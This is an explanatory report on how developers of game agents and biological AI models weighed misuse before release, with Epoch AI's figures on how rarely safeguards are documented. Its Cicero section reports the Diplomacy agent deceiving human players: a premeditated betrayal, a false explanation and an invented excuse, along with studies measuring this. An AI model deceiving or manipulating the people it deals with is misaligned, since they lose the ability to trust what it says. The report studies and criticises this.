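Cicero combines a language model with a planning program. The planner predicts what every player will do, given the board and the conversations so far, and chooses Cicero's moves. It passes the expected actions of Cicero and its partner to the language model as "intents", and the language model writes a message to match. Filters then remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would harm Cicero's position.

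Cicero's language model was small, with 2.7 billion parameters. Meta's researchers first trained it on internet text and then on nearly 13 million messages from human games, using 256 graphics processors. They did not report the cost, but the hardware alone puts Cicero well beyond Pluribus's budget.

Bakhtin and colleagues made the system "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners" mainly through the intents. When Cicero discussed the current turn, its messages reflected the moves it planned at that moment. To teach the language model this link, the researchers labelled the human messages with the help of a second model, trained only on conversations that seemed truthful. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes Cicero as honest in the sense that the language model always tries to communicate the planner's actual strategy.

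This is a narrow kind of honesty, and the paper describes several ways it could fail. Cicero recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message, so a statement that was true when sent could become false a minute later. For future turns, the intents came from a model that imitated human players, so a promise about next year was not based on Cicero's own plan. In a test on 1,013 messages, the filter for messages that contradicted the plan caught only 65 per cent of the ones it should have.

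The planner also gave Cicero a lot of freedom to abandon what it had said. It chose the move with the highest value of

u(a) + λ log τ(a),

where u(a) is the expected value of move a for Cicero, τ(a) is the probability that a human would make that move after the same conversation, and λ sets how much the conversation matters. Bakhtin and colleagues set λ at 0.003 for Cicero's own moves, lower than the value they used to predict other players. If a win counts as 1, and the conversation makes a betrayal 90 times less likely than the promised move, Cicero would still prefer the betrayal if it were worth about 0.014 more. The system expected other people to keep to the conversation more closely than it did itself.

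### What Meta checked before publishing Cicero

*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Meta's FAIR Diplomacy Team, 2022) includes a section on ethical considerations that covers privacy, offensive language, manipulation and the decision not to tell players about the bot.

The privacy work was the most concrete. The website that supplied the games removed personal details automatically, and the researchers checked its method against 100 games that people had redacted by hand. They also built filters that stopped most toxic messages, and reported that Cicero used masculine pronouns too often.

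The team acknowledged that an agent might learn to manipulate people by nudging them towards its own objective. They wrote that in Diplomacy this could affect only plans in a board game, but that the same technology could teach somebody a skill or defraud them. They called for more research before anyone deployed it in the real world. They described the risk fairly, but did not say how often Cicero misled its opponents or report any attempt to find out.

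Cicero's opponents did not know they were playing a machine, although the website told users in general terms that it took part in AI research. The researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and expected players to treat a known bot differently. In an earlier experiment without conversation, some players had tried to identify the bot so that they could attack it. After the Cicero games, the team told all the players about the bot and asked permission to publish their conversations.

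Meta published the code with the paper. In Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022), an announcement for a technical audience, the company said it hoped others would build on the work "in a responsible manner" and invited researchers to submit a proposal if they wanted the game data. This managed access protected the privacy of the people in the data but did not restrict use of the agent. Meta was less clear about whether it had also released the models. The technical announcement mentions only code, while Meta's *CICERO* (2022), written for the general public, refers to "the code and models".

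### The dispute over deception

In *AI Deception*, published the following year, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the records of Cicero's games and found behaviour that Meta's paper had not reported. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of a goal other than the truth, a definition that does not require a machine to have beliefs or intentions.

Park and colleagues' main example is a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend England if anyone moved there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they could attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception, and argue that Cicero cannot simply have changed its mind, because it had arranged the betrayal before it made the promise.

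In another game Cicero, playing as Austria, broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the human player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. On a third occasion Cicero was offline for ten minutes and, when a player asked where it had been, claimed to have been on the phone with a girlfriend.

These examples differ in how much they count against Meta's account. A broken agreement may have matched Cicero's plan when it was made, and Meta's researchers had never designed Cicero to keep its agreements in all circumstances. The claim about the girlfriend was plainly false, but the honesty controls concerned moves on the board, and a model trained on human chat will imitate human excuses. The North Sea case is the most damaging. Cicero might have changed its plan between messages, so that each message matched its plan when sent, or the imperfect filter might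 have let a false promise through. Either way, the person playing England received a false assurance from a system whose makers had described it as largely honest.

According to The Washington Times (2024), Meta replied that its models were trained only to play Diplomacy, a game known for encouraging deceit. This is a good answer to the charge that Cicero wronged its opponents, since people who play Diplomacy accept that others may lie to them. It is a weaker answer to concerns about risk, because Meta AI had promoted Cicero on the grounds that, although it could only play Diplomacy, the technology behind it was "relevant to many real world applications". The reply also does not address whether the original claim about honesty was accurate.

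Park and colleagues found examples of deception but did not measure how common it was. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tried to measure this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), using 24 new games with 69 human players, who all knew that at least one opponent was a machine. Copies of Cicero filled the other places. Before each round of negotiation, the humans recorded their planned moves. The researchers used software to translate messages into intended moves and compare them with the players' actual moves.

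Cicero won 20 of the games. It broke commitments to humans in 0.76 per cent of its messages to them, while humans broke commitments to each other in 1.5 per cent of theirs. The human players nevertheless marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of those from other humans.

The comparison by message, however, makes Cicero look more reliable because each copy sent about 205 messages per game, while each human sent about 107. The software detected about 1.3 broken commitments per game by each copy of Cicero and 1.4 by each human, counting commitments to both humans and machines, so by that measure Cicero was about as unreliable as the people it played.

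Even these figures are rough, because only about half the messages the software flagged were actual broken commitments, and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones. It also could not detect false offers of alliance or deceptions spread over a long conversation, such as the North Sea betrayal. The study therefore gives little reason to think Cicero was unusually deceptive, but it does not contradict the examples from the earlier games.

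Wongkamjan and colleagues also questioned Park and colleagues' view that deception helped Cicero to win. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, they let some copies talk freely, limited others to messages about moves, and gave others random messages from old games. The best form of communication added only 0.2 territories, while playing as France instead of an average country added 2.8. Human opponents might respond more to conversation than copies of Cicero do, but when Cicero tried to change a human's move, it succeeded 10.9 per cent of the time, about half the human rate. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

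Park and colleagues wanted regulators to treat any AI system capable of deception, including specialised ones, as at least "high risk", with compulsory risk assessment and documentation. This seems disproportionate for Cicero, and the rule would also cover Pluribus, which bluffs because good poker requires it. To correct the record in 2022, it would have been enough for someone outside Cicero's team to read a sample of its games and look for broken promises before the team described it as honest. Park and colleagues later did much the same with the published transcripts.

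### Photographs and voices

Two systems from 2023 posed a more direct risk to people who had never agreed to take part. PIGEON began as a class project by three graduate students at Stanford University. They trained it on a few hundred thousand Street View images, a small dataset for the time, from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players work out where a picture was taken. It beat Trevor Rainbolt, one of the best-known players, by six games to none.

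The students saw that the same skill could help a stalker locate someone from a holiday photograph. They published their code so that other academics could check the work, but withheld the weights. As with Pluribus, the developers themselves decided to describe the method without releasing the finished product.

General-purpose models caught up within two years. In April 2025, soon after OpenAI released its o3 model, users found that it could often locate a photograph from details such as vegetation, road markings and architecture. Sam Patterson, a highly ranked GeoGuessr player, lost a five-round match to o3, which did well even when he planted false coordinates in the image files. OpenAI said it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information.

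Withholding PIGEON's weights therefore at best delayed wide access to this ability. The delay still had some value, and a company that runs a chatbot can refuse requests, keep records and ban users. But extending frontier policies such as Meta's and OpenAI's to narrow systems would not have covered PIGEON's main risk, because those policies address severe or catastrophic harm, and locating one person from one photograph would not normally count as that.

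Voicebox, a speech model that Meta announced in June 2023, raised a similar problem. It could remove noise, edit speech and imitate a person's voice from a two-second recording. Meta had trained it on more than 50,000 hours of audiobooks. The company released a paper and audio samples but withheld the model and code, citing the risk of misuse. Its researchers also built a classifier to distinguish Voicebox's output from real speech, so they had tested at least one defence against that misuse.

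Other developers soon released models similar to the one Meta withheld. In October 2024, a group led by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University released F5-TTS, a voice-cloning model that uses a closely related method, and made its code and weights public. A company can keep its own system private, but when several groups are close to achieving the same ability, the least cautious group determines when the public gets it.

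### A game agent built on a general model

By 2025 game agents were becoming harder to distinguish from general models. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced that November, plays three-dimensional video games by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. Unlike Pluribus, it can follow spoken or written instructions, explain what it is doing and attempt games it has not seen before. It uses Google's general-purpose Gemini model to reason, and can improve by practising tasks that Gemini sets and scores.

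Google DeepMind released SIMA 2 only as a limited preview for a small group of academics and game developers. It said it had worked with its internal Responsible Development and Innovation team, and drew particular attention to the agent's ability to improve itself. This is more of a process than the earlier teams described, but the announcement gave no capability threshold and did not specify what result would have stopped the preview.

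SIMA 2 is also harder to classify than the older agents. Google's tests of Gemini may cover some of the agent's abilities, but not any it gained from further training in virtual worlds. Google's frontier policy could apply if the company treated SIMA 2 as a version of Gemini, but might not if it treated the agent as a game-playing system. An agent that can learn to use unfamiliar software through a screen and keyboard has more obvious uses outside games than a poker program does.

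### How far the cases generalise

The clearest evidence that these decisions were ad hoc comes from Facebook, which helped to withhold Pluribus in 2019, published Cicero's code in 2022 as Meta, and withheld Voicebox in 2023. Each choice is defensible, since players could have used Pluribus almost immediately to cheat others of money, Cicero was of little use outside its game, and voice cloning had an obvious use in fraud. But the company published no common standard that an outsider could have used to predict the three decisions or to know what evidence might have reversed them.

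The teams also chose which harms to examine, and tended to pick those closest to the task, such as cheating at poker, privacy in photographs and impersonation with voices. These are often the main dangers, and specialists are well placed to spot them, but nobody had to look further. Cicero's developers examined privacy and offensive language carefully, but left outsiders to check their most distinctive claim about the system's behaviour.

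Estimating how often developers skip a risk assessment would require a list of models compiled without regard to fame. The systems described here are well known because they beat famous players or came from large laboratories, and journalists asked their developers about safety. Developers who withhold a model usually explain why, whereas a team that posts its weights without considering misuse may leave no record of the decision. The sample therefore probably makes specialised AI research look more cautious than it is. It may also make the research look more dangerous, since a model that predicts crop yields or sorts galaxies rarely attracts such attention.

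## Releases of scientific models

The makers of several well-known biological models have published some account of how they considered misuse, which most developers of game agents have not done. These accounts vary considerably in length and detail, and the main public documents on AlphaGenome do not include one.

### How Google DeepMind assessed AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 takes descriptions of molecules, such as the amino-acid sequence of a protein and the letters of a piece of DNA, and predicts the three-dimensional shape the molecules form together. Biologists use these shapes to find, for example, the part of an enzyme that a drug might block. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, announced the model on 8 May 2024.

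Griffin, Howard and colleagues explained in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* why Google DeepMind thought it could release the model safely. The company began considering AlphaFold's effects on biosecurity in 2020, when few people discussed the subject. For AlphaFold 3, its Responsible Development and Innovation team worked with the model's developers and outside experts to assess the probability and size of the likely risks and benefits. An internal Responsibility & Safety Council then reviewed the assessment and commented on the release.

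Google DeepMind also consulted more than 50 experts over the course of the AlphaFold project, in fields including DNA synthesis, virology and national security. They may not all have examined AlphaFold 3.

The argument for releasing AlphaFold 3 begins with what the model does. Griffin and colleagues observe that biosecurity specialists worry mainly about chatbots and biological design models. They place AlphaFold 3 in neither group because it predicts the structure of molecules the user already has in mind.

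Griffin and colleagues then compare AlphaFold 3 with what scientists could already use. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, held about 200,000 structures determined by experiment, including some from viruses and other pathogens. Google DeepMind had also helped publish 200 million protein structures predicted by an earlier version of AlphaFold. Griffin and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold 3 brings no "material uplift in risk" compared with other readily available structure-prediction tools. They add that using AI to design a worse pathogen is technically hard, that they knew of no credible report of anyone trying it, and that there are easier ways to cause harm without AI.

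This conclusion may well be right, but an outsider cannot check it from the note. Griffin and colleagues do not name the experts, report any test results or state what finding would have stopped the release. They also call the model "revolutionary", which makes it less obvious that older tools are a fair comparison. The model could be revolutionary and the conclusion still right if better structures do not help with the hardest steps for an attacker, such as laboratory work, but the note does not go through the steps of an attack to show this.

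This is an example of the rising baseline that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. The comparison included Google DeepMind's own earlier releases, and the next one will include AlphaFold 3.

The distinction between predicting and designing has also become less clear. Biohub's researchers used ESMFold2, a structure-prediction model, to design new proteins. AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push* (2026) reports that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, plans to use AlphaFold 3 to help design antibodies that work against whole families of viruses. Both projects are beneficial, and neither is evidence that the 2024 assessment missed a serious danger. But a predictor can be an important part of a design process, so a reviewer needs to consider how people will use a model as well as what it produces alone.

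### The protest over AlphaFold 3's code

At first, scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through AlphaFold Server, a free website for non-commercial research. Google DeepMind blocked a small number of viral protein sequences on the server. Griffin and colleagues presented this as an experiment in screening, without claiming that AlphaFold 3 needed screening. They hoped to learn how to avoid blocking legitimate work before more powerful models arrived.

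The server had other limits that had little to do with viruses. Users could run only a few predictions a day and could not model most potential drugs. *Nature* published the paper with pseudocode instead of code, and more than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter objecting that neither reviewers nor readers could run the model to check the published claims.

Pushmeet Kohli, who co-wrote the biosecurity note, told *Nature* that Google DeepMind withheld the code because it had to balance wide access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. Biosecurity does not explain the decision, since the company had just concluded that it could release AlphaFold 3 safely. The server therefore included a small safety experiment, but its restrictions were mainly commercial.

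Within days of the launch, Google DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. On 11 November 2024 it put the code online for anyone to download and offered the weights to academics who applied for them. This was a form of managed access, in which the company decided on each request and limited use to non-commercial research. But the server's block on viral sequences does not apply when a university runs the model on its own computers.

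Other groups had meanwhile started to rebuild the model from its published description. By early 2026 similar systems had nearly matched its performance, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. At least one of the newer models, Boltz-2 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is open source and can also predict how strongly a potential drug binds to a protein. Google's application form therefore restricts much less now than it did in 2024.

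### The viruses left out of ESM3 and Evo 2

EvolutionaryScale and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, tried to make their models safer by choosing the training data. A model trained on few examples of a type of sequence should be worse at analysing or generating sequences of that type. This can work even when the developer publishes the weights and can no longer filter requests.

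In June 2024, EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, the protein model whose status under EU law is uncertain. For the smallest version, the only one with open weights, the company removed viral proteins from the training data, along with proteins from the pathogens and toxins on the US government's list of select agents. It then tested how well this version predicted the effects of mutations and reported worse results for viral proteins than for others.

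This is a sensible complement to the filtered service for the two larger versions, because the version anyone can copy is smaller and contains less information about viruses. But vaccine researchers and other scientists who study viruses for good reasons get a weaker tool unless they use the company's service.

Evo 2 works with DNA instead of proteins. Given a stretch of DNA, it estimates which letters are likely to come next. Researchers can use these estimates to generate new sequences or to judge whether a mutation is likely to be harmful. The Arc Institute developed it with the chip company NVIDIA and several universities, posted a preprint in February 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in March 2026.

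The developers trained Evo 2 on genomes from all domains of life but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms such as animals, plants and fungi. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an article marking the *Nature* publication, gives safety as the reason. The developers kept bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, because doctors may one day use them to treat antibiotic-resistant infections. Researchers have since used Evo 2 to design working bacteriophages, so the exclusion preserved at least one use the developers cared about.

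The team tested whether the omission had worked and confirmed that Evo 2 was worse at modelling the sequences of human viruses and at making predictions about them. In red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to get harmful results, the sequences Evo 2 generated for proteins from disease-causing viruses were "effectively random". The Arc Institute concludes that a bacteriophage designed with the model would be very unlikely to damage human cells.

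These tests are useful because they check the safeguard directly and other scientists can try to reproduce the result the Arc Institute reports. They are also more specific than anything in the AlphaFold 3 note. However, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, warns against treating such a safeguard as proof of safety, because users can undo the omission of data once the weights are public. The tests therefore support the claim that Evo 2 was safe as released, but give less assurance about versions that others might modify.

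The Arc Institute released far more than EvolutionaryScale did. It published versions of Evo 2 with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, together with the training data, and called it the largest fully open biological AI model at the time of the preprint. By the time of the *Nature* paper, Evo 2 had more than 88,000 downloads from GitHub and more than 100,000 from Hugging Face, though many of these will be repeat or automatic downloads.

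The open release of Evo 2 brought some of the benefits that supporters of openness expect. One group applied the model to the genetics of Alzheimer's disease, and another applied it to farm animals. A third condensed it into a smaller model for studying how DNA folds inside cells, which cut the time and memory needed for later analysis by a factor of 500. Such work is difficult or impossible through a filtered website.

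The Arc Institute cannot withdraw Evo 2, so its assessment before release mattered more than EvolutionaryScale's assessment of the largest ESM3 model. The institute seems to recognise that its present approach may not last, since it writes that later biological models will need further safety work as they become more capable.

### The public record on AlphaGenome

AlphaGenome takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how active the genes are in different tissues, how the cell cuts and rejoins their RNA copies, and how tightly it packs each region of the DNA. Scientists can study a mutation by comparing the model's predictions for the DNA with and without that mutation. The model is valuable for research on rare diseases and cancer because most human genetic variation lies outside the regions that code for proteins, and the effects of this noncoding variation are hard to interpret.

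Google DeepMind offered AlphaGenome through an online service from June 2025 and released the weights in January 2026, when *Nature* published the paper. The model card on Hugging Face has detailed benchmark results, the licence terms and a list of limitations, including poor predictions of how DNA more than 100,000 letters away from a gene influences it. The card has no assessment of misuse.

Model cards are often brief, so the assessment might be elsewhere. The main text of the *Nature* paper, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva et al., 2026), discusses the model's scientific weaknesses at some length but not its potential misuse. In the original announcement, *AlphaGenome* (Avsec and Latysheva, 2025), the developers warn that they have not validated the model for clinical use. They promise to work with outside experts so that as many people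 as possible benefit, but they describe no biosecurity review.

Google DeepMind may have reviewed the model without publishing the review. By 2024 it had a team and a council that assessed such releases, and the same team was involved with the game agent SIMA 2 in 2025. At least one of them probably looked at this model, which is among the company's most prominent scientific models. But outsiders cannot check the reasoning in an unpublished review, and smaller laboratories cannot copy it.

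The conditions for obtaining the weights suggest that Google DeepMind was mainly concerned with commercial use. A user has to log in, fill in some fields and accept the terms, after which requests are "processed immediately", presumably by automatic approval. The company gets a record of who asked, but this is not managed access in the sense of checking a person's identity or purpose.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) open with a summary of the main restrictions, which concern commercial activity, training other AI models and medical use. A later clause forbids "dangerous, illegal or malicious activities". Its examples, helping people make or obtain illegal substances and getting around safety filters, are not specific to genomics. Google can revoke a user's rights and demand that they delete their copy, but it would first have to find out how they had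 used it on a private computer.

AlphaGenome is probably less worrying than a model trained on viruses, because it was trained on human and mouse DNA and predicts the behaviour of sequences instead of writing them. Google DeepMind's *FAQs* note that users can submit DNA from other species but that nobody has benchmarked the results. A reviewer could reasonably have reached a favourable conclusion quite quickly.

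The reviewer could still have considered how AlphaGenome might be used with other models. Avsec and colleagues suggest that it could speed up the design of DNA sequences and predict the properties of sequences that other models generate, citing Evo 2. The Evo 2 team had already combined its model with two older predictors, Enformer and Borzoi, to design DNA that cells would pack in a chosen pattern. Griffin and colleagues had themselves proposed in 2024 that the field should move from assessing single technologies to assessing groups of them. Google DeepMind could have applied that idea to AlphaGenome in a page or two, with very little effort.

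In November 2026, *AlphaGenome 2* (Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) announced a successor to AlphaGenome that predicts the effects of mutations in particular human cell types. Google DeepMind offers it to non-commercial researchers through an online service and to businesses through Google Cloud. The company could therefore screen or monitor requests, which it cannot do when people run the earlier model from its weights.

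### Whether the 2026 bioresilience statement covers specialised models

*Our approach to bioresilience*, a joint statement by Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs from 16 July 2026, sets out a programme to prevent the misuse of AI in biology, detect outbreaks and respond to them. It lists four steps that Google DeepMind follows to keep "our models, like Gemini" safe: threat modelling, evaluations, mitigations and monitoring. This wording does not make clear whether the company reviews models such as AlphaGenome in the same way.

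"Like Gemini" could mean that Gemini is one example among all the company's models, or that the process is only for general-purpose models of that type. The second reading seems more likely because the statement aligns this work with Google's Frontier Safety Framework, whose definition of a frontier model excludes AlphaFold and AlphaGenome.

The longer version of the statement, as summarised by AI News, also focuses on Gemini. Google DeepMind uses expert red-teaming and randomised controlled trials to judge whether Gemini could help someone overcome the obstacles that currently prevent an attack. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers that flag risky activity in real time and searches its logs for subtler patterns of misuse. AI News reports no comparable tests of the specialised models.

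The statement presents AlphaFold, AlphaGenome and Isomorphic's drug-design software mainly as defences that could help scientists understand a new pathogen or design a treatment for it. Google DeepMind also acknowledges, according to AI News, that combining a model like Gemini with specialised biology models will make it more capable in biology. Even if the company tests Gemini with those tools, it might miss the risk from someone who downloads AlphaGenome and connects it to another company's chatbot.

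Google DeepMind could not have applied the fourth step, monitoring, to AlphaGenome's open weights, so it would have had to rely on the other three.

In one of the defensive projects, Google DeepMind is exploring whether technologies like AlphaGenome could help to detect and characterise pathogens from their DNA. The work is at an early stage and may fail. If it succeeded, it would be less reassuring that AlphaGenome was trained only on human and mouse data, and the company should review any safety assessment that relied on that limit.

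Google DeepMind was more cautious about access to its newer general systems. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that the company is giving trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity organisations wider access to its models and agents, which counts as a "low-risk" restricted release under its safety framework. Helen King, the company's vice-president of responsibility, told Axios that it would not launch a model that had reached a critical capability level without appropriate safeguards, and that no model had reached that level so far. She cited evaluations that Google runs throughout development, but the article does not mention whether the company runs them on specialised models.

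Companies that make DNA to order already compare requests with lists of known pathogens and toxins, a protection that applies regardless of which AI model somebody used. As part of the programme, Google DeepMind supports making this screening mandatory in the United States, but it accepts that AI can now help design sequences that work like a dangerous one without closely resembling it. It is therefore studying whether SynthID, its system for marking AI-generated images and text, could also mark biological sequences.

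A watermark of this kind would help only with sequences from models whose developers had built it in. In the longer term, the company aims to use a sequence's function to predict whether it is dangerous. This would apply to designs from any source, but the company describes it as an unsolved technical problem. Even good screening would protect only when somebody orders DNA, and would not settle whether a developer should publish a model.

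### Isomorphic's private engine

Isomorphic Labs has kept its most capable system, the drug design engine IsoDDE, private, but published a 27-page technical report on it in February 2026. IsoDDE predicts how a protein and a potential drug fit together, how strongly they bind, and how antibodies attach to their targets. Isomorphic says it outperforms Boltz-2 and slower physics-based methods.

Isomorphic has no plans to reveal how the models behind its system work. Its president, Max Jaderberg, called them "profoundly different" from other efforts. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who is building open versions of AlphaFold, told Scientific American that Isomorphic's system was a major advance but that "we know nothing of the details".

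Isomorphic probably keeps its engine private for commercial reasons. It has agreements with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions of pounds, and it is developing its own drugs. The Scientific American article mentions no safety reason for keeping the engine private. Isomorphic may have assessed the risks anyway, but keeping the engine private is not evidence that it did.

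Secrecy limits misuse, whatever the motive, but it is not very dependable protection. A company that keeps a model private for profit can license or publish it when its business changes, and no safety finding would prevent this. Competitors may also catch up. Gabriele Corso, who helped to develop Boltz-2, described IsoDDE's results as a new baseline "to match — but also to pass", and thought that researchers could make many of the improvements with data already available.

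The Arc Institute published its safeguard for Evo 2 and the results of testing it, while the public knows almost nothing about how Isomorphic considered misuse of IsoDDE. Counting private models as safer releases would miss this difference, because it would class IsoDDE as careful and Evo 2 as careless.

### What the careful releases have in common

AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Evo 2 all came from developers with unusually large resources. Google DeepMind is part of one of the world's largest companies, EvolutionaryScale started with $142 million from investors, and the Arc Institute worked with NVIDIA. Biohub, which assessed ESMC before releasing it, is also far larger than an ordinary university laboratory. These organisations could afford to pay staff for work that did not improve the model.

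Two of them also clearly drew on expertise from outside the technical team. Google DeepMind had its 50 consultants, and the Arc Institute worked on Evo 2 with Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford University whose laboratory helped plan a responsible release. A machine-learning group that trains a protein model for a journal paper may not know anyone who could provide this kind of help.

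*AI and biosecurity* (2024), an article in *Science*, argues that voluntary assessment of new biological models "will not be sufficient" because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, most model developers lack expertise in biosecurity, and there is no standard way to evaluate the risks. Hernandez-Boussard, Jaspreet Pannu and Madelena Ng contributed to both the article and Evo 2. They evidently did not think that the voluntary precautions taken for Evo 2 would spread to the rest of the field unaided.

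The article compares biological models with research on human subjects and on live Ebola virus, where scientists accept formal oversight before work begins. The comparison is persuasive about incentives, since good intentions are no more reliable in computing than in a hospital. It is less persuasive about the size of the danger, because Ebola is known to kill people, while the harm from protein and DNA models is still mostly forecast. On present evidence, it would be hard to justify overseeing AlphaGenome as strictly as a high-security laboratory, but it would be reasonable to ask its developers to publish a short assessment.

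The careful reviews all ended with the developer releasing the model. The precautions affected only details, such as which viruses to leave out, which sequences to block and which versions to keep on a server. This could be because the models were fairly safe, or because developers were judging work they had spent years on. No independent reviewer could have delayed a release, so it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

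## How often published biological models are reviewed

In early 2026 Epoch AI published a database of 1,196 AI models in biology released since September 2024. The database is more representative of what ordinary laboratories release than AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Evo 2, which had well-funded developers. Epoch AI found a documented pre-release risk assessment for only 2.5 per cent of the models in the database, and more than half of the assessed models were general-purpose language models.

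### How Epoch AI built the database

The researchers searched two indexes of academic papers, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and the chemistry preprint server ChemRxiv, and found roughly 34,000 candidates. They used a small language model, GPT-5-mini, to label each paper's relevance "yes", "no" or "maybe" from its title and abstract. They kept the maybes, because missing a relevant paper would be worse than screening an irrelevant one, and then filtered again using the full texts. They used another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to extract the details of each biological model from the paper's PDF, with supporting quotations.

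Epoch AI staff reviewed 72 "notable" models by hand. A model counted as notable if it came from a well-known group, appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, or had a paper with more than 100 citations or a GitHub repository with more than 1,000 stars. For the other 1,124, staff relied on the language models but also checked every entry that reported a safeguard.

This check removes false positives but not false negatives. If Gemini missed a paragraph about biosecurity in an obscure paper, probably nobody noticed, so the percentages may be somewhat too low.

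The definitions are fairly strict. A pre-release risk assessment is a formal process, such as threat modelling or a consultation with biosecurity experts, that takes place before the decision to release. A risk-related evaluation tests whether a model can perform a dangerous task, such as generating the sequence of a pathogen. Ordinary accuracy tests do not count, and neither does a developer's claim that the benefits outweigh the risks. Excluding such claims seems right, since developers can make them without assessing anything. Safeguards include filtering a model's outputs, restricting access and removing dangerous sequences from the training data.

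### Frontier language models and other biological models

Epoch AI's database also includes frontier language models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are useful for biological research although their developers did not build them for it. These models are a tiny part of the database but account for most of the safety work recorded in it.

Based on the published percentages, about 30 of the 1,196 models (2.5 per cent) have a risk assessment. About 18 of these (60 per cent) are frontier language models and about 12 are not. About 28 models (2.3 per cent) have risk-related evaluations, of which about 19 (68 per cent) are frontier language models and about 9 are not.

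Of the models, 38 (3.2 per cent) have a documented safeguard. The rate is 95 per cent among frontier language models and 1.4 per cent among the rest. These percentages imply that 21 of 22 frontier language models have a documented safeguard, as do 17 of the 1,174 other models.

| Documented practice | Frontier language models (22) | Other models (1,174) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release risk assessment | 18 (82%) | 12 (1.0%) |
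| Risk-related evaluation | 19 (86%) | 9 (0.8%) |
| Any safeguard | 21 (95%) | 17 (1.4%) |

The overall figures of 2.5 and 3.2 per cent therefore combine two very different groups. They would be lower if the search had found more small academic models, and higher if the researchers had added more chatbots. About 1 per cent is the better estimate for biological models.

Even that may slightly overstate how often narrow systems are reviewed. Epoch AI gives two examples from outside the frontier group, Evo 2 and Google's AI Co-Scientist, and the second is a research assistant that Google built on its general-purpose Gemini model.

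A model's prominence explains only part of the difference. Of the 72 notable models, 25 (35 per cent) have safeguards. If all 22 frontier language models count as notable, which seems likely, only 4 of the other 50 notable models (8 per cent) have safeguards, compared with about 1 per cent of the less prominent models. The numbers are small, but a notable biological model still seems much less likely to have a safeguard than a frontier language model.

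The two groups also use different safeguards. Of the frontier language models with safeguards, 95 per cent filter requests or answers while running, and 62 per cent restrict access. Only one of the 17 other models with safeguards uses this kind of filtering. For eleven of them, developers used further training or similar techniques to prevent hazardous outputs, and for six, developers filtered the training data, as Evo 2's developers did.

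### Who builds the models and how open they are

Universities produce the vast majority of the models in the database, followed by research institutes and companies. Companies are far more prominent among the notable models. The United States and China together account for most of the models. These patterns are approximate because Epoch AI had information on institutions for only about 72 per cent of the models. Of the 865 models with this information, 249 involved organisations from more than one country, which could make it harder to decide whose rules apply.

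Most developers share at least some of what other scientists need to use their work. About 58 per cent provide the code for running the model, 46 per cent the training data, 28 per cent the training code and 23 per cent the weights. Only 3.8 per cent of the models are available solely through an API, a programming interface that lets the developer control access.

The figure for open weights is surprisingly low. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, which covered nearly a hundred models in early 2024, found that the vast majority had code and weights that anyone could download. Those were mainly protein, DNA and RNA models, while the newer database has a much wider mix. Its researchers also counted weights as open only if the paper explicitly mentioned them, so they may have missed some that developers only put in the repository.

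Missing weights are also a weak barrier when a model is small and its developers have published the code and data, because someone with the right skills could retrain it.

### Why the earlier count does not show a trend

In *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov announced an earlier version of this work, which covered more than 360 models. Fewer than 3 per cent of them, about ten at most, had any safeguard. Bengio and colleagues put the figure at 3 per cent of 375 tools, apparently drawing on the same project.

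The earlier figure of 3 per cent and the newer figures of 3.2 and 1.4 per cent don't reliably show whether anything has changed, because the models were collected differently. According to Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation*, the earlier models came mainly from a literature review that aimed to cover the most historically important models and significant ones from 2023 and 2024. The newer database relies on an automated search for anything relevant since September 2024.

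These methods could bias a comparison in either direction. Many older models were released when few people discussed misuse, which would lower the earlier rate. But selecting important models would raise it, since Villalobos and Atanasov found that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards. They also counted risk evaluations as safeguards, while the newer findings list them separately. The earlier database was limited to models trained directly on biological data, so it would have excluded a research assistant that only calls other models.

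A fair comparison would use the same search method and definitions for both periods. Until someone makes one, the two counts are better evidence that documented safeguards are rare than of any trend in how common they are.

### How many of the models need a review

A low rate of review is worrying only if some of the unreviewed models needed review. Models for protein engineering and for designing small molecules, such as potential drugs, make up nearly half of the database. A model that helps chemists choose between versions of a painkiller may have few risks for its developers to assess. The same is true of many of the 253 fine-tuned models among the 1,196. Developers built 58 of these on ESM-2, often to predict one property of a protein.

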